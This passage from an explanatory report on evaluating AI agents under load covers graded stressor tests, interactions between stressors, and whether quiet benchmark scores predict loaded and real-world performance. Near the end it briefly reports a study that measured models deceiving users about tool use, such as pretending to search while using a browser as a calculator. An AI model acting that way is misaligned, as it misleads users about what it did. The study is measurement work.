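| Noise of fixed difficulty, mixed with clean attempts | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
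| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Most of the benefit came from including some noise, and raising its difficulty added only 1.5 points. The scores are all multiples of 0.25, which fits 100 tasks with four runs each. If so, the 1.5 points are the difference between 86 and 80 successes in 400 runs, which could easily be chance.

Putting noise in every attempt was worse than using none, even on the noisy tasks. This resembles the early overload that human trainers worry about. But the software can't calculate the loss without clean attempts, so removing them probably also removed the gradual increase, and the result can't show which change mattered.

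The full method improved the model's scores overall and also made it less sensitive to noise. Averaged over six types of task, Qwen3-8B scored 28.6% on quiet tasks and 22.1% on noisy ones after ordinary training, a loss of about 6.5 points. After training with rising noise, it scored 29.9% and 25.9%, a loss of about 4 points. The test used the same categories of noise as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would cope with an unfamiliar kind.

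The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, used the same approach on a model with 560 billion parameters. Compared with training without noise, this approach raised the score on a noisy version of VitaBench from 13.3 to 20.5 and on a noisy version of τ²-bench from 62.2 to 67.1. Scores on tests without noise rose by about a point. The comparison doesn't include training with constant noise, so it supports training on noise but not raising it in steps. Lee and colleagues also got gains with a fixed set of distractors. A developer therefore has good reason to mix tasks with and without noise in training, but only weak evidence that the order matters.

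### A procedure for a graded test

The tester first checks that the agent can do this kind of work without added load, using pilot tasks that won't appear in the main test. If the agent fails most of them, a loading test won't reveal much until the tasks are easier or the agent is improved.

The next step is to add one stressor at a time at low, medium and high levels, with the others off. The levels should come from usage records. Suppose 120 of 200 past tasks came with unrelated messages. Of those 120 tasks, half had 30 messages or fewer, 80% had 90 or fewer, and 95% had 200 or fewer. Reasonable low, medium and high levels would then be 30, 90 and 200 messages.

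Niu and colleagues provide a useful model for clutter. Their low, medium and high levels disturb about 35%, 65% and 100% of the files in a workspace, but no more than three, six and ten files per task. In a folder of 40 files, the high level would therefore disturb only a quarter of them. The number of distractors per disturbed file also rises, so a larger loss could come from either change. A tester who copies the design should raise one at a time and report the actual numbers of disturbed files and distractors per file.

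The medium and heavy workloads that Zhu and colleagues used in AOS-Bench also differ in more than the number of tasks. Half of the heavy tasks need more computing power, and tasks arrive every three minutes on average in the heavy workload, compared with every two in the medium one. To isolate the effect of adding tasks, a tester could keep the ten tasks of a medium workload at the same arrival times, add ten others between them, and score only the original ten.

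*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines levels for two stressors, tool failures and changes to the request, and tests them in combination. Tools fail on 5–10%, 15–20% or 25–30% of calls. Light changes to the request include synonyms and different date formats, and medium changes add distractors and mid-task corrections. The experiment used 20 tasks, three levels of wording, two levels of tool failure, two agent designs and two repeats, for 480 runs per model. Combining the stressors is worth copying because it can show whether they do more harm together. The wording levels are less useful for finding a breaking point because the medium level adds new kinds of changes as well as more changes.

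After testing stressors alone and in combination, the tester should run a realistic mixture of them. An easy way to build one is to draw past tasks at random and give each test run the demands recorded for one of them, so that combinations common in past tasks are also common in the test.

The last condition should include a stressor that nobody used while adjusting the agent's instructions or harness, much as Driskell and colleagues tested people under a stressor those people hadn't trained with. In *AgentPerturb*, disturbances that affected the same target tended to harm the same tasks, so the new stressor should affect something different. If the earlier stressors all involved messages and files, the tester could use a calendar that shows some meetings in another time zone.

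### When two stressors do more harm together

Suppose an office tests three stressors, each on or off, on the same 200 tasks. This gives eight conditions, or cells. The results in the table are invented.

| Unrelated messages | Tool failures | Interruptions | Success (%) | Loss (points) | Sum of single losses | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 80 | – | – | – |
| On | Off | Off | 75 | 5 | – | – |
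| Off | On | Off | 72 | 8 | – | – |
| Off | Off | On | 76 | 4 | – | – |
| On | On | Off | 55 | 25 | 13 | 12 |
| On | Off | On | 70 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Off | On | On | 69 | 11 | 12 | −1 |
| On | On | On | 50 | 30 | 17 | 13 |

Unrelated messages lowered the score by 5 points and tool failures lowered it by 8, but together they lowered it by 25. This is an interaction, meaning the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. When the file tool fails, the agent may look for the price list in its messages. It would find the right one there if there were no unrelated messages, but with them it would often find an old one. The logs of the failed runs would show whether this happened.

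*MedDialBench* (2026) found interactions of this kind when language models acted as doctors and questioned simulated patients who behaved in difficult ways. When patients fabricated information and also showed a second difficult behaviour, the models reached 70 to 81% of the performance predicted from the separate effects. For pairs of behaviours without fabrication, they reached 97 to 109%. The size of the interaction also varied between models. With patients who were both fabricating and incoherent, DeepSeek reached 53% of its predicted performance and Gemini reached 86%.

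In the invented example, the interaction between messages and tool failures is

success with both − success with messages − success with failures + quiet success = 55 − 75 − 72 + 80 = −12

To check whether the extra loss could be due to chance, the tester does the same calculation for each task, scoring success as 1 and failure as 0, then finds the average and its standard error. If a task's results in any two cells have a correlation of 0.5, slightly lower than in the earlier 200-task example, the standard error is about 4.5 points and the 95% confidence interval for the extra loss is about 3 to 21 points. Chance would produce an interaction this large about once in 140 tests, or once in 50 after correcting for the three pairs. If each cell used different tasks, the standard error would be 6.3 points and the result would no longer be significant.

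The other four cells, with interruptions on, give a second estimate of 50 − 70 − 69 + 76 = −13. Averaging the two gives an extra loss of 12.5 points and narrows the interval to about 6 to 19. If the two estimates had been very different, the average would have hidden the effect of interruptions on the interaction. If tasks share a session, the tester should resample whole workloads, as before.

The last row of the table needs care. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests three features of a prompt at three levels each, in all 27 combinations. It defines the three-way interaction as the actual result minus the result expected from adding the three separate effects. In the example, that is 50 − 63 = −13. But nearly all of this comes from the interaction between messages and tool failures. Subtracting the interactions of all three pairs leaves only −1, so there is no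 sign that combining all three stressors has an effect beyond those of the pairs.

### Counting the runs

With three stressors at four levels each, including off, a full grid has 64 conditions. Running 200 tasks once in each takes 12,800 runs. The procedure above needs far fewer:

| Part of the test | New conditions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet condition | 1 | 200 |
| Three stressors, each alone at three levels | 9 | 1,800 |
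| Three pairs and all three together, at the top level | 4 | 800 |
| Realistic mixture and unfamiliar stressor | 2 | 400 |
| Total | 16 | 3,200 |

Testers often save more by running only half of the eight cells, but the results can be badly misleading. Interruptions alone lower success by 4 points. But suppose the tester runs only the quiet condition and the three pairs. The two cells with interruptions average 69.5% and the two without average 67.5%, so interruptions seem to raise success by 2 points. With only these four cells, the tester can't separate the effect of interruptions from the interaction between the other two stressors.

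It is safer to run all three stressors together before deciding whether to run the pairs. This takes 200 runs instead of 800. If the loss is close to 17 points, the sum of the single losses, the tester may decide to skip the pairs. Here the loss is 30 points, so the pairs are worth running. The check is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of about 6 points, and it can miss two interactions that cancel each other out. Repeating the quiet condition improves precision most, because errors in the quiet score count double in this comparison.

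Fitting a curve can also reduce the number of conditions. The model in *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) covers four kinds of stress, including contradictory evidence and overload. It has about 17 numbers to estimate, covering the direct effect of each stress, curvature, interactions between pairs and two more complex terms. A full grid with three levels of each stress would have 81 conditions. But a smooth curve can hide a sudden break, such as a drop when the history first becomes long enough for the harness to compact it.

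### Mistakes that distort a graded test

An agent with a low quiet score, meaning its score without stressors, has few points to lose when the load rises. After ordinary training, for example, Qwen3-8B passed only 4.5% of Chen and colleagues' quiet travel tasks. A low quiet score can also hide interactions between stressors. If an agent with a quiet score of 20% loses 12 points to one stressor and 15 to another, it can't lose 27 points to both together because it has only 20 to lose.

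Very easy tasks cause the opposite problem. One of Gupta's agents completed every scheduling task when the tools worked. Two agents with perfect scores may differ greatly in how much load they can handle, and a light load may not reveal the difference. Using both easy and hard tasks, and reporting the results separately, reduces both problems.

A "high" load can be more severe for one stressor than for another. If an agent loses 20 points with 200 unrelated messages and 10 points when 30% of tool calls fail, the messages aren't necessarily the worse problem, because nobody has shown that the two loads are equally severe. Setting both levels at the same percentile of the records makes them equally rare, so the comparison is fairer. The same setting can also produce different loads on different tasks. Gupta's scheduling tasks took an average of 2.1 tool calls and the travel tasks took 5.4.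 If each call has a 20% chance of failing, about 37% of scheduling runs would have at least one failure, compared with 70% of travel runs.

A top level far beyond anything in the records also distorts the result, because nearly every agent will fail if the tester keeps adding messages. If 95% of the office's affected tasks have 200 messages or fewer, a failure at 5,000 may help a developer find a technical limit, but it shouldn't count against the agent in a purchasing decision. The tester can report results at such levels separately.

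The tester should decide in advance when to stop and what counts as breaking. Three stressors at three levels give nine comparisons with the quiet condition, so the tester should also correct for multiple tests. Checking the results as they come in further raises the chance of a false alarm. A tester who checks after every 40 tasks in a 200-task run and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false alarm on a single comparison, instead of the intended 5%.

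Before the first run, the tester should write down the load levels, the number of tasks and the lowest acceptable success rate. For example, the breaking point might be the lowest level at which success falls below 70%. The tester should then run that level again with new tasks, because choosing the first bad result favours levels where the agent was unlucky.

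## Checking whether the quiet score predicts loaded performance

A loaded test costs more than a quiet one, so an office may hope to rely on quiet scores alone. Whether that works depends on whether the office wants to predict the agents' success rates under load, their ranking under load, or how far each agent's score falls under load. The invented scores below show how the answers can differ.

| Agent | Quiet (%) | Loaded (%) | Loss (points) |
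|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| C | 70 | 52 | 18 |

The quiet test ranks the agents correctly but greatly overestimates their success rates under load. Agent A is still the best choice under load, even though its success rate drops the most. A buyer who has already decided to use an agent needs only the ranking. An office that requires at least 70% success needs the loaded rate, and no agent here reaches 70% under load.

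### Order and level in AgentNoiseBench

The customer-service results that Wang and colleagues published for τ²-bench are a good place to check this, because they cover 25 model configurations with and without tool noise. The correlations and counts below are calculations from those published scores, which have two decimal places. Writing q for a configuration's quiet score, l for its score under tool noise, and q̄ and l̄ for the averages, the correlation is

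r = Σ(q − q̄)(l − l̄) / √[Σ(q − q̄)² × Σ(l − l̄)²] = 0.230 / √(0.255 × 0.246) ≈ 0.92

The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.42. So the order largely survived the noise and the level did not. The rank correlation, which uses only each configuration's place in the order, is 0.89. (It is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.)

| Configuration | Quiet (%) | Tool noise (%) | Loss (points) | Retention |
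|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, reasoning | 87 | 56 | 31 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 81 | 61 | 20 | 0.75 |
| GLM-4.6, no reasoning | 74 | 48 | 26 | 0.65 |
| o3, reasoning | 70 | 57 | 13 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 58 | 31 | 27 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 53 | 37 | 16 | 0.70 |

Qwen3-Max ranked first of the 25 models in the quiet condition. It lost the most points under noise but still ranked joint fourth. o3 lost the fewest points and rose from joint eighth to joint second.

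Quiet scores predicted these losses poorly, with a correlation of about 0.25. Even that may be too high, because a lucky quiet run raises both the quiet score and the apparent loss. Quiet scores correlated better with retention, at about 0.53, so stronger configurations tended to lose slightly more points but keep a larger share of their success. Wang and colleagues conclude that general ability and robustness to noise are not strongly related. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.92 between quiet and noisy scores, because an agent's noisy score depends mostly on how well it performs without noise.

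An office that already has loaded results for other agents can predict the level more accurately. A straight line fitted to the 25 data points gives a noisy score of about 0.90 times the quiet score, minus 16 points, with a typical error of 4 points. But the line works only for the load it was fitted to. Noise in user messages lowered the average score by 7 points, compared with 22 for the load used to fit the line, although the quiet scores predicted the agents' order even better (r = 0.97).

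A correlation of 0.92 also makes the quiet test look more useful than it would be to most buyers. The quiet scores range from 47% to 87%, and almost any load will leave an agent at the top of that range ahead of one at the bottom. Buyers usually choose among agents with similar scores. Among the eight configurations with quiet scores from 69% to 75%, the correlation drops to about 0.26. With so few points, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, but the noisy scores of those eight ranged from 46% to 57%, and their quiet scores did little to predict the differences.

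In 164 pairs of configurations, the quiet scores were at least 10 points apart. The higher scorer stayed ahead under tool noise in 160 of these pairs, tied in two and fell behind in two. In another 83 pairs, the quiet scores were 1 to 5 points apart, and the higher scorer stayed ahead in only 48. A lead of at least 10 points therefore predicted the order under this load fairly reliably, while a lead of 1 to 5 points did little better than chance. These counts are a rough guide rather than a general rule, because many pairs share a configuration and some configurations are the same model with reasoning on and off.

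Changing the tasks reordered the configurations more than adding noise did. The same 25 configurations also have quiet scores on VitaBench, which correlate with their quiet scores on τ²-bench at only about 0.65. An office that tests agents on another company's tasks may therefore introduce a larger error than it would by leaving out the load.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used part of a benchmark to predict results on the whole, and also found that agents' rankings could be predicted more reliably than their scores. Across eight agent benchmarks, the best methods of choosing tasks gave average rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. Score predictions were much less stable, and the share of variance they explained fell from 90% to 65% when the agent used a harness that was absent from the data. The rank correlations are high partly because the smaller set of tasks also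 counts towards the full score. Loaded performance is harder to predict from a quiet run, because the two runs share tasks but not results.

### How little five systems can show

In AOS-Bench, where tasks arrive in a stream on one machine, Zhu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.6 between isolated and stream scores on medium workloads. On heavy workloads the correlation was 1.0, so the five systems finished in the same order. These results do not establish that isolated scores predict performance better under heavy loads than under medium ones.

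Five systems can finish in 120 orders, and 21 of those give a rank correlation of 0.6 or higher. If the isolated scores had no bearing on the stream scores, a result like the medium one would therefore still turn up about 18% of the time. Only one order gives 1.0, so the heavy result probably reflects a real relationship, but it can't show how strong that relationship would be among twenty systems.

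Small differences in scores can also change the correlation a lot. GLM-5.3 scored 74.9% on isolated medium tasks and Kimi-K3 scored 74.3%. If Kimi-K3 had scored one point higher, the correlation would have been 0.8. The scores themselves are more informative here. The two systems were 0.6 points apart in isolation and 14 points apart in the stream, so systems that nearly tie in the quiet condition can perform differently under load.

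### New scenarios in the AssetOpsBench competition

So far, the agents faced the same tasks in both conditions. An office also wants to know how an agent performs on tasks that nobody used while adjusting it. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested this, with 149 registered teams building agents for the maintenance of industrial equipment.

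Every team had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track, teams changed the prompts that divide a job among specialist agents. In the execution track, they changed how the agents carry out a fixed plan. Teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios with types of equipment the teams had not seen.

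| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with both scores | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score (%) | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Average hidden score (%) | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

On the planning track, the public scores predicted the teams' ranking fairly well but were 11 points too high on average. On the execution track, the average barely changed, but there was no sign that the ranking carried over. The team that led on the public scenarios fell from 73% to 45%, while two others rose from 45% to 64%.

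Thirteen teams are too few to support the conclusion by Patel, Shyalika and colleagues that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.64 to 0.45, which includes a moderate positive relationship. The scores were also coarse, since each of the 11 scenarios was worth 9 points and the 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. If the scenarios were equally difficult, the score of a team with a true success rate of 55% would typically miss that rate by about 15 points. Even if the teams' true rates had a standard deviation of 10 points and kept exactly the same order on the hidden scenarios, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores would be only about 0.3. A narrow spread of ability is quite likely because every team used the same model.

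Planning scores probably fell partly because each team's best public entry was chosen, and the best of many attempts tends to be lucky. The public test had also stopped distinguishing between the leading entries. An entry equivalent to the organisers' starter template tied for the top public score of 73%. Three of the more elaborate planning entries had public scores between 71% and 73%, but hidden scores of 45%, 55% and 64%.

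The competition didn't compare quiet and loaded runs, so it can't show how load affects a ranking. It still gives testers reason for caution, because repeated tuning against a visible test can leave that test uninformative, and 11 tasks are too few to rank similar agents.

### A proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

Psychologists say that a test has predictive validity if its scores predict a later outcome, as when multiple-task scores predicted success in flight training. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose building this into leaderboards for agents. They would check whether a ranking holds in three increasingly difficult situations:

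- on scenarios held back from the same benchmark
- on a different type of equipment, for example ranking agents on chillers and testing them on hydraulic pumps
- on altered versions of the same scenarios, with reworded requests, renamed machines, shifted dates or irrelevant material

The third is close to a loaded test. In a cited benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the vague wording of real equipment operators.

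Each agent c would then receive a score that rewards good average performance and penalises instability:

PV(c) = α × mean score − β × variation in rank − γ × spread of scores across scenarios

The variation in rank is the standard deviation of the agent's rank across the new situations, and the spread is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores. The weights α, β and γ would be chosen using the held-back scenarios, so that the resulting ranking best predicts the ranking in the two harder situations.

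Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fitted the weights or run the experiment, but they state what results would count against their position. For instance, they would give it up if rankings carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 or more in most of the new situations. Publishing such conditions in advance is good practice, but some are too easy to meet. One requires the old and new top tens to overlap by less than 0.85, measured as the number of agents in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Replacing a single agent gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, which is enough to meet the condition.

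For a single agent, the formula measures something closer to consistency than to predictive validity, which is a property of a test because a correlation needs many agents. The formula also subtracts places in a ranking from a success rate, so the weights have to convert between units. In the competition, a similar mismatch meant that one part of the final score, intended to count for 10%, had almost no effect because it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. The penalty can also be unstable. If scenarios are simply passed or failed, the interquartile range is 1 for an agent that passes 74% of them and 0 for one that passes 76%, so a two-point difference could change the penalty from its maximum to zero.

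A tester can apply this idea without the formula by reporting how well the quiet order matched the loaded order, alongside how well the orders from two separate sets of quiet runs matched each other. If the two quiet sets correlate at only 0.88, a correlation of 0.85 between quiet and loaded runs is about as high as anyone could expect. The 0.85 threshold doesn't account for this variation between runs, so a noisy test could fall below it even if load had no effect on the order.

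### Does a loaded test predict real work better?

The case for loaded tests assumes that they predict performance at real work better than quiet tests do because they resemble that work more closely. This is plausible, but no published study appears to have compared the same agents' quiet and loaded scores with their results at work. METR compared messier and cleaner tasks, but all of them were test tasks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on deployed systems.

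This is partly because few organisations have both kinds of data. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the teams in the case studies had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and giving different versions to different users. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reviews 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often disappointed in use. Cases like these can show that a gap between benchmark results and performance in use occurs, but they can't show how often it does.

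*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. The researchers studied more than 15,000 people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and randomly assigned a model to each conversation. After each piece of work, users could rate the agent from one to five stars. They rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 had done better on six of seven related benchmarks.

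They then compared benchmark differences with rating differences for seven kinds of work. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the two sets of differences correlated at 0.66. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they describe a weak negative relationship, with a correlation of −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text. But the seven pairs of figures in the table give about +0.30. Neither the reported nor the recalculated correlation means much with seven points and so few ratings behind each. One of their overall rating differences, based on 150 ratings per model, had a 95% interval of about 8 points either side. Some kinds of work had as few as 35 ratings, which would make the interval roughly twice as wide.

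One of the seven benchmarks resembles a loaded test because it removes details from software problems, making the requests ambiguous. It favoured GPT-5 by 16 points, but users with similarly vague requests preferred Claude Sonnet 4 by 6%. The ordinary version of the benchmark favoured GPT-5 by 2 points, and users with ordinary requests also preferred GPT-5. On this evidence, the ordinary version matched users' preferences better, but a 6% difference in ratings could easily be due to chance. Star ratings also measure satisfaction, which can depend on speed or tone as well as success.

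Some of the gap between agents' test scores and their performance at work has nothing to do with load. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the share of AI-written changes maintainers would accept was still about 24 points below the share that passed the tests. Common reasons for rejection included poor style and damage to other parts of the code. Adding distractors or interruptions to SWE-bench would not reveal these problems, because the grader would still check only the tests. An office should therefore compare the grader's results with the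 judgments of the people who will use the work before it blames a disappointing result on load.

The best evidence about which tests predict real use concerns misbehaviour, not task success. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured how often the new replies contained problems such as deceiving the user about tool use, and compared those rates with the rates after release. They also made predictions from a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble in the past. Where the rate of a problem changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13.

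This suggests that a loaded test should copy ordinary use rather than collect the most damaging conditions. Scores under noise tuned to hurt an agent, as in AgentNoiseBench, may predict everyday performance no better than scores on a clean test. But thirteen cases are few, and the difficult prompts did not load the agent by adding demands to a fixed task.

Realistic material alone was also not enough. For GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations predicted how common problems would be no better overall than assuming that each would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The estimate for one problem, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product. An office that copies its real mail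 into a test but uses a different harness could get similar errors.

An office can run the missing comparison on a small scale. Suppose an agent scored 80% in the quiet condition and 60% under load. The office records both figures as predictions, then gives the agent 100 requests drawn at random from a month's work, including ones staff would normally keep for themselves. If the agent gets 64 right at the first attempt, the 95% interval is about 55% to 73%, which includes the loaded prediction but not the quiet one. To check a predicted ranking of several agents, the office would also have to assign requests to them at random.

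### Why quiet tests can also understate

People at work can split up a job, correct a mistake or try again, while most tests allow one attempt with no help. METR's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours. Anthropic compared this with records of how people use Claude. *Economic index primitives*, a summary of the research, reports that Anthropic's corresponding figures were about 3.5 hours for Claude used through other companies' software and about 19 hours for Claude's own chat site, where a person can respond at each step.

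The tasks are different, and users mostly bring work they expect Claude to manage, so the comparison doesn't show that people make the model nine times as capable. Anthropic did find that success fell as tasks got longer, much as it does in tests. Here too, tests seem to have predicted the direction of the change better than the level of success.

A difference in task mix between the test and actual use can, by itself, hide the effect of load. Suppose an agent completes 90% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones in quiet conditions, and the test contains equal numbers of each. Its quiet score is 60%. If staff give it nine routine tasks for every hard one, its expected success rate rises to 84%. A load that lowers this rate by 10 points would leave it at 74%, still well above the quiet score. An office that compared only the 60% and the 74% would conclude that real conditions had not hurt the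 agent's performance.

Success at work also depends on the user. Anthropic analysed a million conversations from February 2026 and found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026), the difference remained after Anthropic accounted for the type of task, the model and the country. People may learn to use the model better with experience, but those who kept failing may also have quit before six months.

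Selection can work in the other direction. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a trial in which some software developers left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. METR thinks its raw data therefore understated the benefit of AI. Many developers also ran agents on several tasks at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

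Faults in a test can also lower its scores. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring error that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on one set of tasks, and overly strict marking that understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17% on another. They treat inferring capability from a score and inferring usefulness at work from capability as separate steps, either of which can fail. A quiet score can be too low because the first step fails and too high because the second does, and the two errors may partly cancel out.

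### What a report may claim

The table uses the example of an agent that repairs scripts, with invented results.

| Evidence | A claim it supports | A claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet score | "The agent repaired 80% of these scripts at the first attempt in a clean folder." | "It will repair about 80% of our scripts." |
| Matched quiet and loaded scores | "Two hundred unrelated messages lowered its success on these scripts by 20 points." | "It copes badly with pressure." |
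| Field results | "Staff accepted 64% of its repairs to scripts drawn at random in March." | "Clutter caused the other 36% to fail." |

Quiet scores alone can also indicate which agent is likely to do better under load, provided the lead is large. In the τ²-bench results, a lead of 10 points was usually enough. Agents separated by a smaller gap should be reported as tied until someone has tested them under the load in question. Quiet scores can't be used to estimate how many points an agent will lose unless similar agents have already been tested under the same load. Even then, losses vary between agents, and on τ²-bench they ranged from 13 to 31 points.

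A loaded score supports claims about a named model and harness under the particular load and level tested. It doesn't show that the agent is "robust" in general, because another stressor may affect it differently. Even if the load looks realistic, the score can't be used to forecast success at work until someone has checked it against real results.

Field results are the only direct evidence of how well an agent does its job, but they also depend on its users, including which tasks they choose and how much help they give. Anyone reporting field results should say who chose the tasks, how many attempts the agent had and who judged the work. To claim that a particular demand caused the failures, they also need matched runs, or a period in which the office added or removed that demand for a random half of the requests.
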